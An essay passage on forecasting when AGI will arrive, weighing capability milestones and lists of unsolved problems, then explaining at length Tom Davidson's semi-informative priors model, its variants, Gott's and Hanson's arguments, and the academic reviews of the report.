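Erdil and Besiroglu gave several concrete examples, which makes their view easier to check than most. In April 2025, Erdil thought AI systems couldn't book a flight properly, but expected them to manage it by the end of the year. He didn't consider this milestone important, because booking flights is only a small part of any job, even a travel agent's. AI systems have since become much better at using computers. AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

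Besiroglu said it would be a substantial update if an AI could download a newly released game from the online store Steam, with no tutorials in its training data, and finish it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar on a smaller scale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Astra later scored 62.7% and 99.9%. With OpenAI's software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games.

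These games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and are much simpler than most on Steam. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI. But learning an unfamiliar game from scratch was one of the clearest gaps Erdil and Besiroglu named, and much of it closed within months.

Long-term coherence has held up better as an example. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours on tasks it completes half the time, but for only 70 minutes on tasks it completes 80% of the time. It also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent and approved time off indiscriminately. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

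Erdil and Besiroglu's calendar implies that AI should have gained about half of one major capability in the twenty months since the interview. Growth in compute implies less, because even a fivefold increase each year would add little more than one order of magnitude over that period. Progress in autonomy looks larger than either estimate, which is evidence against the slowdown that a date of 2045 requires. The evidence isn't strong, because a random process could easily produce one fast arrival.

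### Lists of unsolved problems

Other lists consist of unsolved research problems and vary greatly in length. The list whose author sees no progress from language models has six items. Hendrycks and colleagues name five barriers: abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, spatial memory, hallucinations and continual learning. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks nothing fundamental is missing. In a June 2025 interview that *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* quotes, he predicted that people looking back from 2035 would find no essential ideas beyond Transformers, large-scale training, reasoning and the ability to handle several kinds of data.

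A list like this gives the number of items but not how long each will take. Hendrycks and colleagues identified five barriers, from which they concluded only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Even an average duration wouldn't be enough. Suppose a list of six problems is complete and each takes ten years on average. If each solution depends on the one before, the whole list takes 60 years. If a single idea solves all six, it takes ten. If separate teams work on all six at once, and each problem has the same chance of being solved every year, the average wait for the last solution is

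10 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 24.5 years

The first term is the wait for the first solution, which is short because solving any of the six problems ends it. The last term is the wait for the final solution, which takes ten years on average, however long people have already worked on that problem. When five of the six problems are solved, the list is 83% complete, but on average only 59% of the time has passed.

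The forecast also depends on whether AGI requires every item. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a list of ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If ten items behaved like the problems in this example, it would take 29 years on average to complete all ten, but only 14 to complete eight.

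## How can one forecast AGI without estimating the fraction?

Lists of abilities and unsolved problems depend on a guess about what AGI requires. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) avoids that guess by treating AI research as a long run of attempts that have all failed so far and calculating how likely the next ones are to succeed. It gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Davidson focused on 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organization that published the report, had written in 2016 that AI powerful enough to transform society had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

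### What the isolated forecaster knows

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns from the yearly messages how many AI researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and that AGI still doesn't exist. The forecaster also knows that science has often reached ambitious goals within decades, that most experts consider AGI possible in principle, and that inventions that change society as much as AGI would are very rare. Davidson also supposes that someone has told the forecaster that AI would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim, because nobody could have known this in 1956.

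The messages leave out what AI systems can do, how they work, what AI researchers predict and how much computation AGI might need. The isolated forecaster therefore can't make even modest arguments, such as the reasonable one in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2023 because the best systems were still some way from it.

Davidson doesn't estimate the percentage of the research done or list the remaining steps, because such judgments are difficult and a forecaster may be wrong about which steps AGI requires. But he thinks it makes sense to extrapolate where people can measure progress toward a target, as with the number of transistors on a chip. For AGI, he wants only a starting point that people can adjust later.

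Someone who starts with a probability of 5%, for example, can then raise or lower it based on the remaining evidence. In 2021, the full report for Open Philanthropy suggested that the weakness of existing systems should lower the probability for the next few years, while surveys of AI researchers should raise it for the coming decades. Economic history supported adjustments in both directions. American income per person had grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that a technology will soon transform the economy. But several models of the world economy over the very long run predicted much faster growth this century.

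### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation begins with a puzzle posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even if you have seen only three days. The same method gives AGI a 0% chance, because 64 years of research have not produced it.

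Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N trials, of which s were successes, his rule of succession gives

chance of success in the next trial = (s + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the share of successes we would get by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

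For AGI, s is zero, so the chance of success next year is 1/(N + 2). To see why, suppose we mark a random point p on a line from 0 to 1. Each year we mark another random point, and the year counts as a success if the new point falls below p. If all N years have failed, every yearly point lies above p, so p is the lowest of N + 1 points. The next point is equally likely to take any of the N + 2 places in the order, and the year succeeds only if it takes the lowest, which has a chance of 1/(N + 2).

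If AI research began at the end of 1956, it had failed to produce AGI in 64 years by the end of 2020. The rule therefore gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. AGI stays away until the end of 2036 only if all 16 years fail:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

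### Why Davidson rejects that answer

In 1957 there were no failed years of research to count, so Laplace's rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Both figures were implausibly high for an ambitious research project.

The rule is so optimistic because it leaves out what kind of goal AGI is. Davidson points out that it makes the same predictions about AGI as about building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived before. But even in 1956 we had a second reason, which is that hard projects usually take a long time. Adding that reason lowers the forecasts for both 1957 and 2036.

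Another problem is that the forecast depends on the length of a trial, even though there is no good reason to prefer one length over another. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson also warns against assuming that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again, a common shortcut based on Laplace's rule. If a building has stood for a month, the shortcut predicts that it will stand for about another month, although we know that buildings usually stand for many years. The shortcut is roughly right only for something that has already lasted much longer than we expected.

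### The four inputs

Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by regretting that some mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. Davidson's basic model has four: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/m, n trials have failed and there are v virtual successes, then

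chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (m + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2 and v is 1.

The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it, and it affects the result more than any other input.

The number of virtual successes, named after the imaginary success in Laplace's rule, controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. Suppose the chance starts at 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a hundred failures in a row would happen only about 37% of the time, so they should lower the estimate more than slightly, but they aren't surprising enough to cut it to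 about a tenth. He prefers a value between a half and one, and mostly uses one. With that value, a first-trial probability of 1/300 conveniently means an even chance of success within 299 trials.

The start date determines which years without AGI count as failures. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy mostly uses 1956. Moving the start to 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, or to 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, changes his central figure by less than one percentage point. Someone could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year since then equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but it would assume that an ancient year was as good an opportunity to build AGI as a modern one. When the report weights years by population,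 economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance is about 3%.

A trial can be a year, a given amount of research or a given amount of computation. Its exact size doesn't matter, because the forecaster can adjust the probability of AGI in the first trial to match. For example, a 1/300 chance in the first year gives the same forecast as a chance of about 1/3,600 in the first month.

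### The central case

Davidson's basic forecast uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and trials of one year. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. With one virtual success, the cancelling leaves a formula that works for any period. If n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next k trials is

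k / (m + n + k − 1)

For 2100, k is 80 and the answer is about 18%.

The forecast has a very long tail. With the same inputs, a forecaster in 1956 would have given a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 600 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 1,200.

The model unrealistically makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later one. To see how much this matters, the Open Philanthropy report tries a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. Requiring all of them makes early success unlikely and shifts the probability to later years. If the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stays at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. This version makes no assumption about how many of the achievements researchers have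 already made.

### Where 1/300 comes from

The forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability, so Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. Some give high estimates and others low ones.

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He cites several fast successes. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. In 1900 treatments for infections were primitive, and by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. The full report lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. He concludes that AGI should have been given at least a 5% chance of arriving in the field's first fifty years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1,000 or more. The examples are all successes, so we can't tell from them how often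 such fields fail. He tries to correct for this with a more cautious estimate of 25% in the first hundred years, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300.

The second class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson suggests only two clear cases: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in ten thousand years is one every five thousand, which would make AGI very unlikely in any given year. But if such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, the yearly chance of one in modern times is between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the technologies that might cause such a change, so its yearly chance should be no higher. Davidson takes 1/100 as an upper limit.

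The third class is a check on the method. If being the goal of a scientific field gives AGI a decent chance, the same reasoning gives other ambitious goals a decent chance too. Davidson supposes that in 2020 scientists were working toward ten transformative technologies. He expects fewer than one to arrive every two decades on average, so the chance for each can't be very high. This argument also suggests a limit of about 1/100, but he puts little weight on it because it needs several doubtful assumptions.

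The last comparison is with well-known mathematical conjectures, which resemble AGI if AGI depends on one deep insight. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | At least 1/1,000 | At least 1% | Most |
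| Transformative technologies | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | Some |
| Other technologies now in development | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

Davidson gives the conjectures the least weight, even though they have the best data, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class he trusts most is loosely defined, and someone else could easily assemble a different list of examples. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the four classes. He favored the upper part of the range and said that if he had to choose one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

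The forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability, since 1/50 would give a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 and 1/3,000 would give 0.5%. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, but he didn't work out what they would imply.

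### Counting researchers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's second method instead counts researcher-years, the sum of the years each AI researcher has worked.

Davidson defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts as the same number of trials as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate nearly all the probability in a period of about twenty years, which he considers overconfident for someone who has no idea how much work AGI needs. Using percentage increases also fits a standard economic model of research, in which equal percentage increases in total effort bring equal percentage improvements in technology. Davidson then assumes that each 1%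 improvement in AI technology is equally likely to lead to AGI.

To connect this method with the first, he needs to know how fast a normal field grows. The number of American researchers grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, each calendar year would be one trial and the forecast would stay at 4%. His preferred estimate for AI is 11%, based on the number of published papers, which makes each year worth about two and a half trials. The 64 years to 2020 then contain about 159 failed trials and the next 16 years contain about 40. The formula gives

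40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

Counting researchers increases the number of past failures as well as future chances, so two and a half times as many trials only doubles the forecast. Other estimates of the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year. Across that range, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 3% to 11% probability of AGI by 2036. Varying the first-trial probability too widens the forecast to between 2% and 15%.

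### Counting computation

Davidson's third method again measures effort in percentage increases, this time in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. To choose a first-trial probability, he needs to know how much extra computation is equivalent to a given amount of extra research.

One way to estimate how much computation research is worth is to look at image recognition. OpenAI found that, over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimates that total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation, so one trial is an increase in computation of a little over 20%.

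He starts the count with the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the roughly $4.6 million spent on training GPT-3 adds almost seven more. Together these count as about 190 failed trials. He expects the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the most expensive training run that year costs $100 million, there will be about 37 more trials and a 7% chance of AGI, rising to about 70 trials and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion.

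He also tries two comparisons with biology. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. The "lifetime" version assumes a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time a training run uses that many operations. The "evolution" version assumes a 50% chance by 10^41 operations, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution performed. It also assumes that AGI is impossible below 10^21 operations, about two weeks of a brain's activity, because developers would have to run a system for at least that long to test it.

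A final version spreads an 80% chance evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 and leaves the other 20% for larger amounts.

| Method | Largest run costs $100 million in 2036 | Largest run costs $100 billion in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compared with computation | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

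The evolution version gives a higher chance than the lifetime version, even though it assumes that AGI probably needs vastly more computation, because past failures lower its forecast less. The lifetime version gave AGI nearly even odds of existing by 2020, when GPT-3 had used about a third of 10^24 operations, so AGI's failure to appear counts heavily. The evolution version starts counting only at 10^21 operations, and training runs had grown by less than three factors of ten since then, so it counts very few failures.

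Davidson weights the two spending assumptions equally and gets a central estimate of 15%, with a range of 2% to 22%. He acknowledges that the biological versions are speculative and depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. The isolated forecaster was supposed to know only how much effort had gone in, and these versions add an estimate of how much effort AGI might need.

### Combining the three

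The methods based on years, researchers and computation give central figures of 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. Davidson takes a weighted average, giving each method a starting weight and then reducing the weight of those that gave AGI by 2020 a higher probability, because the failure to build it by then is evidence about which method is right.

Suppose one method had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another had given 25%. If they began with equal weights, the first should now have twice the weight of the second, or 67% against 33%. The possibility that AGI can never be built also gains weight with every failure to build it, since each failure would be certain if that possibility were true.

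In the central case, years, researchers and computation each start with 30%, and the last 10% goes to AGI being impossible. After 64 years without AGI, these weights become roughly 33%, 26%, 28% and 13%. With $1 billion as the cost of the largest training run in 2036, the versions based on computation give a chance of about 14% on average, and the total is

0.33 × 4.2% + 0.26 × 8% + 0.28 × 13.9% + 0.13 × 0% ≈ 7.4%

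Davidson's own calculation gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. His low and high estimates change the starting weights as well as the first-trial probability:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
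| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts most of its weight on a late start date, so fewer past failures count against it. Davidson chose the weights by intuition. He calls the low and high cases quite extreme, because each combines several separate choices that push the result in the same direction.

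The central forecast rises by only 12 percentage points in the 64 years after 2036. One reason is that Davidson assumes that after 2036 growth in the number of AI researchers slows to the ordinary 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run stops rising. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the chance of AGI in his forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until some time after 2100.

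### How much the failures count

People often argue that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because researchers have tried and failed to build it for so long. Davidson's model can measure the strength of this argument. The table compares the chance of AGI by 2036 for two forecasters, one who keeps the yearly chance fixed despite the 64 failures and one who updates it after each failure.

| First-trial probability | Ignoring the failures | Counting the failures |
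|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures to build AGI so far lower an optimist's forecast much more than a pessimist's. Someone who expected AGI to take about a thousand years learns very little from the first 64 years without it. If each year from 1956 counts as one trial, the failures keep the chance of AGI by 2036 at or below about 20%, however easy AGI seemed at first.

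Davidson concludes, however, that past failure alone doesn't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. The case most favorable to the skeptic starts with Laplace's 50% and counts all the failures since 5000 BC, weighting earlier years by how much the world was changing. It still gives a chance between 5% and 7%.

A forecaster who gives AGI only a 1% chance by 2036 therefore needs another reason. It could be either a belief that AGI looked extremely hard from the start, likely to take many hundreds or even thousands of years, or evidence that the isolated forecaster never receives. Davidson says in a footnote that someone who thinks we can measure how far away AGI is, and how fast we are approaching it, might use those measurements to argue for a very low probability.

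## Does a forecast from effort alone hide an estimate of the fraction?

Davidson's isolated forecaster never estimates how much of the research is done. But any forecast of when AGI will arrive implies a forecast of what fraction of the years leading to it have passed. If AGI arrives at the end of 2084, the field will have taken 128 years to reach it, and half of those years had passed by the end of 2020. Davidson's basic forecast gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2084, so it also implies a 15% chance that at least half of the years had passed by 2020.

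### The implied share

The figures below aren't Davidson's, but they follow from his formulas with a little algebra.

Under Laplace's rule, after 64 years without AGI, the chance that it stays away for another m years is 65/(65 + m). This falls to a half when m is 65, so the median wait is 65 more years and the median share is 64/129, or about 50%. The chance that the share is below any fraction f is

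65f / (64 + f)

which is almost exactly f. There is a 10% chance that less than a tenth of the years have passed, a 50% chance that less than half have, and so on. Someone who starts from Laplace's rule therefore ends up treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as about equally likely.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI in the next m years is 363/(363 + m). The median wait is therefore 363 years, and the median share of the research already done is 64/(64 + 363), or 15%.

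| First-trial probability | Median wait from 2020 | Median share | Chance that the share is under 10% | Under 50% | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 65 years | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 163 years | 28% | 22% | 72% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 363 years | 15% | 39% | 85% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,063 years | 6% | 65% | 94% | 1.5% |

The last column also gives the chance of AGI by 2036, because the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 are 80% of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036. A 4% chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore the same claim as a 4% chance that at least 80% of the years needed to reach AGI had passed by 2020.

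The first-trial probability is in effect a guess about the total effort AGI will take. Choosing 1/300 implies an even chance that AGI takes more than 299 years. Davidson bases that choice mainly on how long ambitious projects outside AI took. He therefore needs a total as much as Hanson does, but he uses a wide range of possible totals.

These are shares of calendar years, and the share of the research could be very different. In Davidson's version based on researchers, each trial is a 4.3% increase in all the research done so far, measured in researcher-years. After 159 failed trials, the median wait is 458 more trials, by which time the total would have grown by a factor of about 240 million. The median share of the research already done is therefore about one part in 240 million. Nobody could do that much research, and Davidson acknowledges that the number of researchers will have to level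 off. The full report for Open Philanthropy calculates what happens if that number grows by about 13% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. AGI then has a 28% chance of taking more than 1.2 million years.

Few people would offer either figure as an estimate of how much research is left. Both figures follow from treating equal percentage increases in effort as equally likely to lead to AGI, without setting an upper limit on the effort it might need.

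### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument in *Nature* in 1993. If there is nothing special about the moment when we observe something, we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is a 50% chance that we are in the middle half, in which case its remaining lifetime is between a third of its current age and three times that age. Gott had tried this on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His method gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

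For AI research at the end of 2020, Gott's method gives an even chance that AGI is between 21 and 192 years away, and a 20% chance that it arrives by 2036. Laplace's rule gives practically the same answer. The Open Philanthropy report explains that as the trials become shorter, Laplace's rule approaches a distribution that depends only on the ratio of future time to past time. Success is then as likely in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure.

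Davidson finds this unreasonable near the start of a project, because after one year of failure it would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the second. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in a period as long as the past effort depends on how long that effort has been:

- After 1 year of failure, the chance in the next year is 0.3%.
- After 30 years, the chance in the next 30 is 8%.
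- After 3,000 years, the chance in the next 3,000 is 48%.

His model approaches Gott's answer only when failures have gone on much longer than anyone expected. AI research hasn't reached that point, so the first-trial probability still matters a lot.

A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar reasoning to observers instead of years. If the number of people who could ask the question grows exponentially, the median observer lives one doubling before the end. Suppose these observers are AI researchers and each year of a researcher's work counts equally. At 11% annual growth, the total doubles in under seven years, so someone asking at the end of 2020 would get a median date of 2027.

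The argument gives the same seven-year wait in every year of such growth, so anyone using it in the 1990s would have got a date that has now passed. Its defenders can reply that most observers live near the end, so most observers who used it would be roughly right. But the result depends on whom we count as an observer. The same growth in researchers led to a median share of 50% in this argument and one part in 240 million in Davidson's model.

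### How this differs from Hanson's method

If we put Davidson's median share into the extrapolation formula, we get his median wait. If 15% of the distance took 64 years, the remaining 85% would take 64 × 0.85/0.15, or about 363 years, at the same rate. The two methods are still very different, because Hanson starts with the share, while Davidson's forecaster could calculate it only after making the forecast.

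Davidson's estimate of the share of research done by 2020 is a range of possibilities. A forecaster who was sure that the share was 15%, and that the pace would stay constant, would give AGI no chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson gives it a 4% chance, all of which comes from the possibility that the share was already at least 80%.

The share also doesn't respond to anything the field achieves. If researchers made a huge advance tomorrow, Hanson's respondents could raise their estimates, but the isolated forecaster wouldn't know about it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median share rises from 15.0% at the end of 2020 to 16.6% at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived, however much progress the field made in that decade. The median wait grows from 363 years to 373, because ten more years without AGI suggest that it is harder than it looked. In Hanson's method, ten years of steady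 progress shorten the wait by ten years.

### Hanson's halfway argument

Hanson's point that AGI is unlikely to arrive early if the field is only halfway depends on how large the steps in progress are. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he called progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large jumps. If it isn't lumpy, he said, the work will take about the average time, perhaps 10% more or less.

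Suppose the average remaining wait for AGI is 200 years in each of two cases. In the first, AGI needs a single breakthrough, which has the same chance of happening at any moment. In the second, it needs 100 small steps, completed one after another. Researchers have finished 50, and each remaining step takes a random amount of time, averaging four years.

| AGI arrives within | One large step | 100 small steps, 50 finished |
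|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | Practically zero |
| 100 years | 39% | Less than 0.001% |
| 150 years | 53% | 3% |
| 200 years | 63% | 52% |
| 250 years | 71% | 95% |

Both cases have the same average wait, but someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the next few years would treat them very differently. If the research consists of one large step, being halfway has no meaning, because the breakthrough either has or hasn't happened.

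Small steps alone don't make an early arrival so unlikely. Suppose AGI needs the same 100 steps, but we have no idea how many are left, so every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The average wait is still about 200 years, but the chance of AGI within five years is now 1.25%. That is half the chance with a single large step, and far higher than if we knew that 50 steps remained. Hanson accepts this, and said in the interview that if you don't know how close you are, the moment of crossing the threshold is still fairly random. His argument therefore needs an estimate of the fraction, which he thinks experienced researchers can supply.

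He also gave evidence that progress isn't very lumpy. The most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and this pattern looks about the same in every academic field. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further. But citations are a poor measure of how far an idea moves a field toward AGI, and the smooth rise in locomotive performance doesn't show how much improvement remains.

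The halfway argument also assumes that the steps keep coming at the same pace. If they came ten times as fast, the remaining 50 would take about 20 years instead of 200. The narrow spread in the table covers only the random timing of each step, so a forecaster who relied on it would be confident in a wrong forecast if the pace changed.

### Several goals, with an unknown number finished

Davidson examined a similar objection with versions of his model in which AGI requires several achievements. The Open Philanthropy report compares this to forecasting when we will have all three of a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building over a kilometer tall. A forecaster would naturally estimate the probability of each and multiply them. AGI might likewise require separate advances in driving, teaching and consulting, or in memory, planning and learning from few examples.

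For the overall difficulty to stay the same, each goal has to be easier than AGI as a whole. To keep a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years, Davidson raises the first-trial probability from 1/300 for one goal to 1/100 for each of two goals and 1/17 for each of ten. With two goals, each has about a 50% chance of success in those hundred years, so the chance of achieving both is about 25%.

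These versions make AGI very unlikely in the 1950s and 1960s but slightly raise the chance for 2036. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must reach the goals in order. With ten goals, the yearly chance of AGI exceeds the basic model's after about 50 years. From then on, the two chances stay within a factor of about two of each other, because the forecaster knows only that at least one goal is left, and it could be the last.

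In an appendix, Davidson shows what happens when the forecaster does know how many are left. He gives each goal Laplace's optimistic 50% chance in its first year and assumes that researchers have been trying to reach it since 1956:

| Goals known to remain in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

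A calculation from Davidson's own model supports Hanson's halfway argument. Knowing that three hard goals remain cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to below 1%, while AGI within a century remains quite possible. Davidson leaves the calculation out of his main results because it requires a controversial judgment about the state of AI, and he set out to avoid such judgments.

The calculation also has a weakness, which he points out. It treats the goals as independent, so the forecaster learns nothing from past successes. If AGI had required reaching 1,000 goals and researchers had reached 997, the last three would look just as hard as if they had been the only ones. But researchers who had come that far would probably have methods that helped with the rest. Language models, for example, brought progress in translation, programming and question answering at about the same time.

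### The reviews

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews of the report, each with Davidson's response: one by Hanson, one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

One objection to the model is that AI research isn't a series of independent trials, like rolls of a die, because researchers build on earlier work. Davidson discusses this most fully in his response to Hájek and Strasser, and gives three answers in the report. If success was impossible in the first decade, a forecaster can start the count later, for example in 1966. A forecaster can also use one of the versions with several goals, or drop the trials and treat the model as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take.

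Davidson expects any other reasonable spread to change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument isn't conclusive. The one exception he can think of is a model that makes AGI especially likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036, which he considers unreasonable for someone who is deeply uncertain. But a forecaster who knew that half the research was done would have good reason to use such a model, so Davidson's result is robust only if we know nothing about the fraction.

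The third answer also helps answer a complaint from a commenter on Epoch AI's explanation of the report. The commenter thinks it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and calls the method useless. Davidson could drop the term and say that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the field's first hundred years, which people could understand even if they rejected the number.

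Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. His main objection was to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. We might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because we know it is fair or because we know nothing about it, and the number alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a median fraction of 15% that follows from ignorance deserves much less confidence than a 15% estimate from people who have measured how much of the research is done.

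Halpern would keep several probability distributions, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimizes regret. Davidson answered with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally plausible forecasts and far away in the other four. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximizes expected value won't invest. But not investing could leave them 2 worse off than investing would have, while investing could leave them at most 1 worse off than not investing. Minimizing the worst regret therefore favors investing.

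Davidson agreed that averaging the distributions is appropriate only for people who maximize expected value, and said he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Halpern also thought the model didn't deal adequately with changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster should recalculate after each one, and a hostile government or a war could change the chances completely. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out considerations that nobody has thought of, and called it one perspective among several.

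In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson complained that the report's assumptions were scattered. The published report partly answers this by listing its four inputs in the executive summary. Davidson later said that the reviews by Halpern and by Hájek and Strasser criticized the precision of his numbers and the use of a single probability, but did not argue that the estimate was too high or too low.

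### What the isolated forecaster would think in 2026

The simplest update is to count the years since 2020. Some people already call existing systems AGI, but none of these systems meets Davidson's definition, which requires matching any human at virtually any cognitive task for no more money than the human would cost. The Open Philanthropy report calculates that if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the basic model with 1/300, the 4.2% chance falls to 2.6% by the end of 2026, because only ten years are left and there have been 70 failures.

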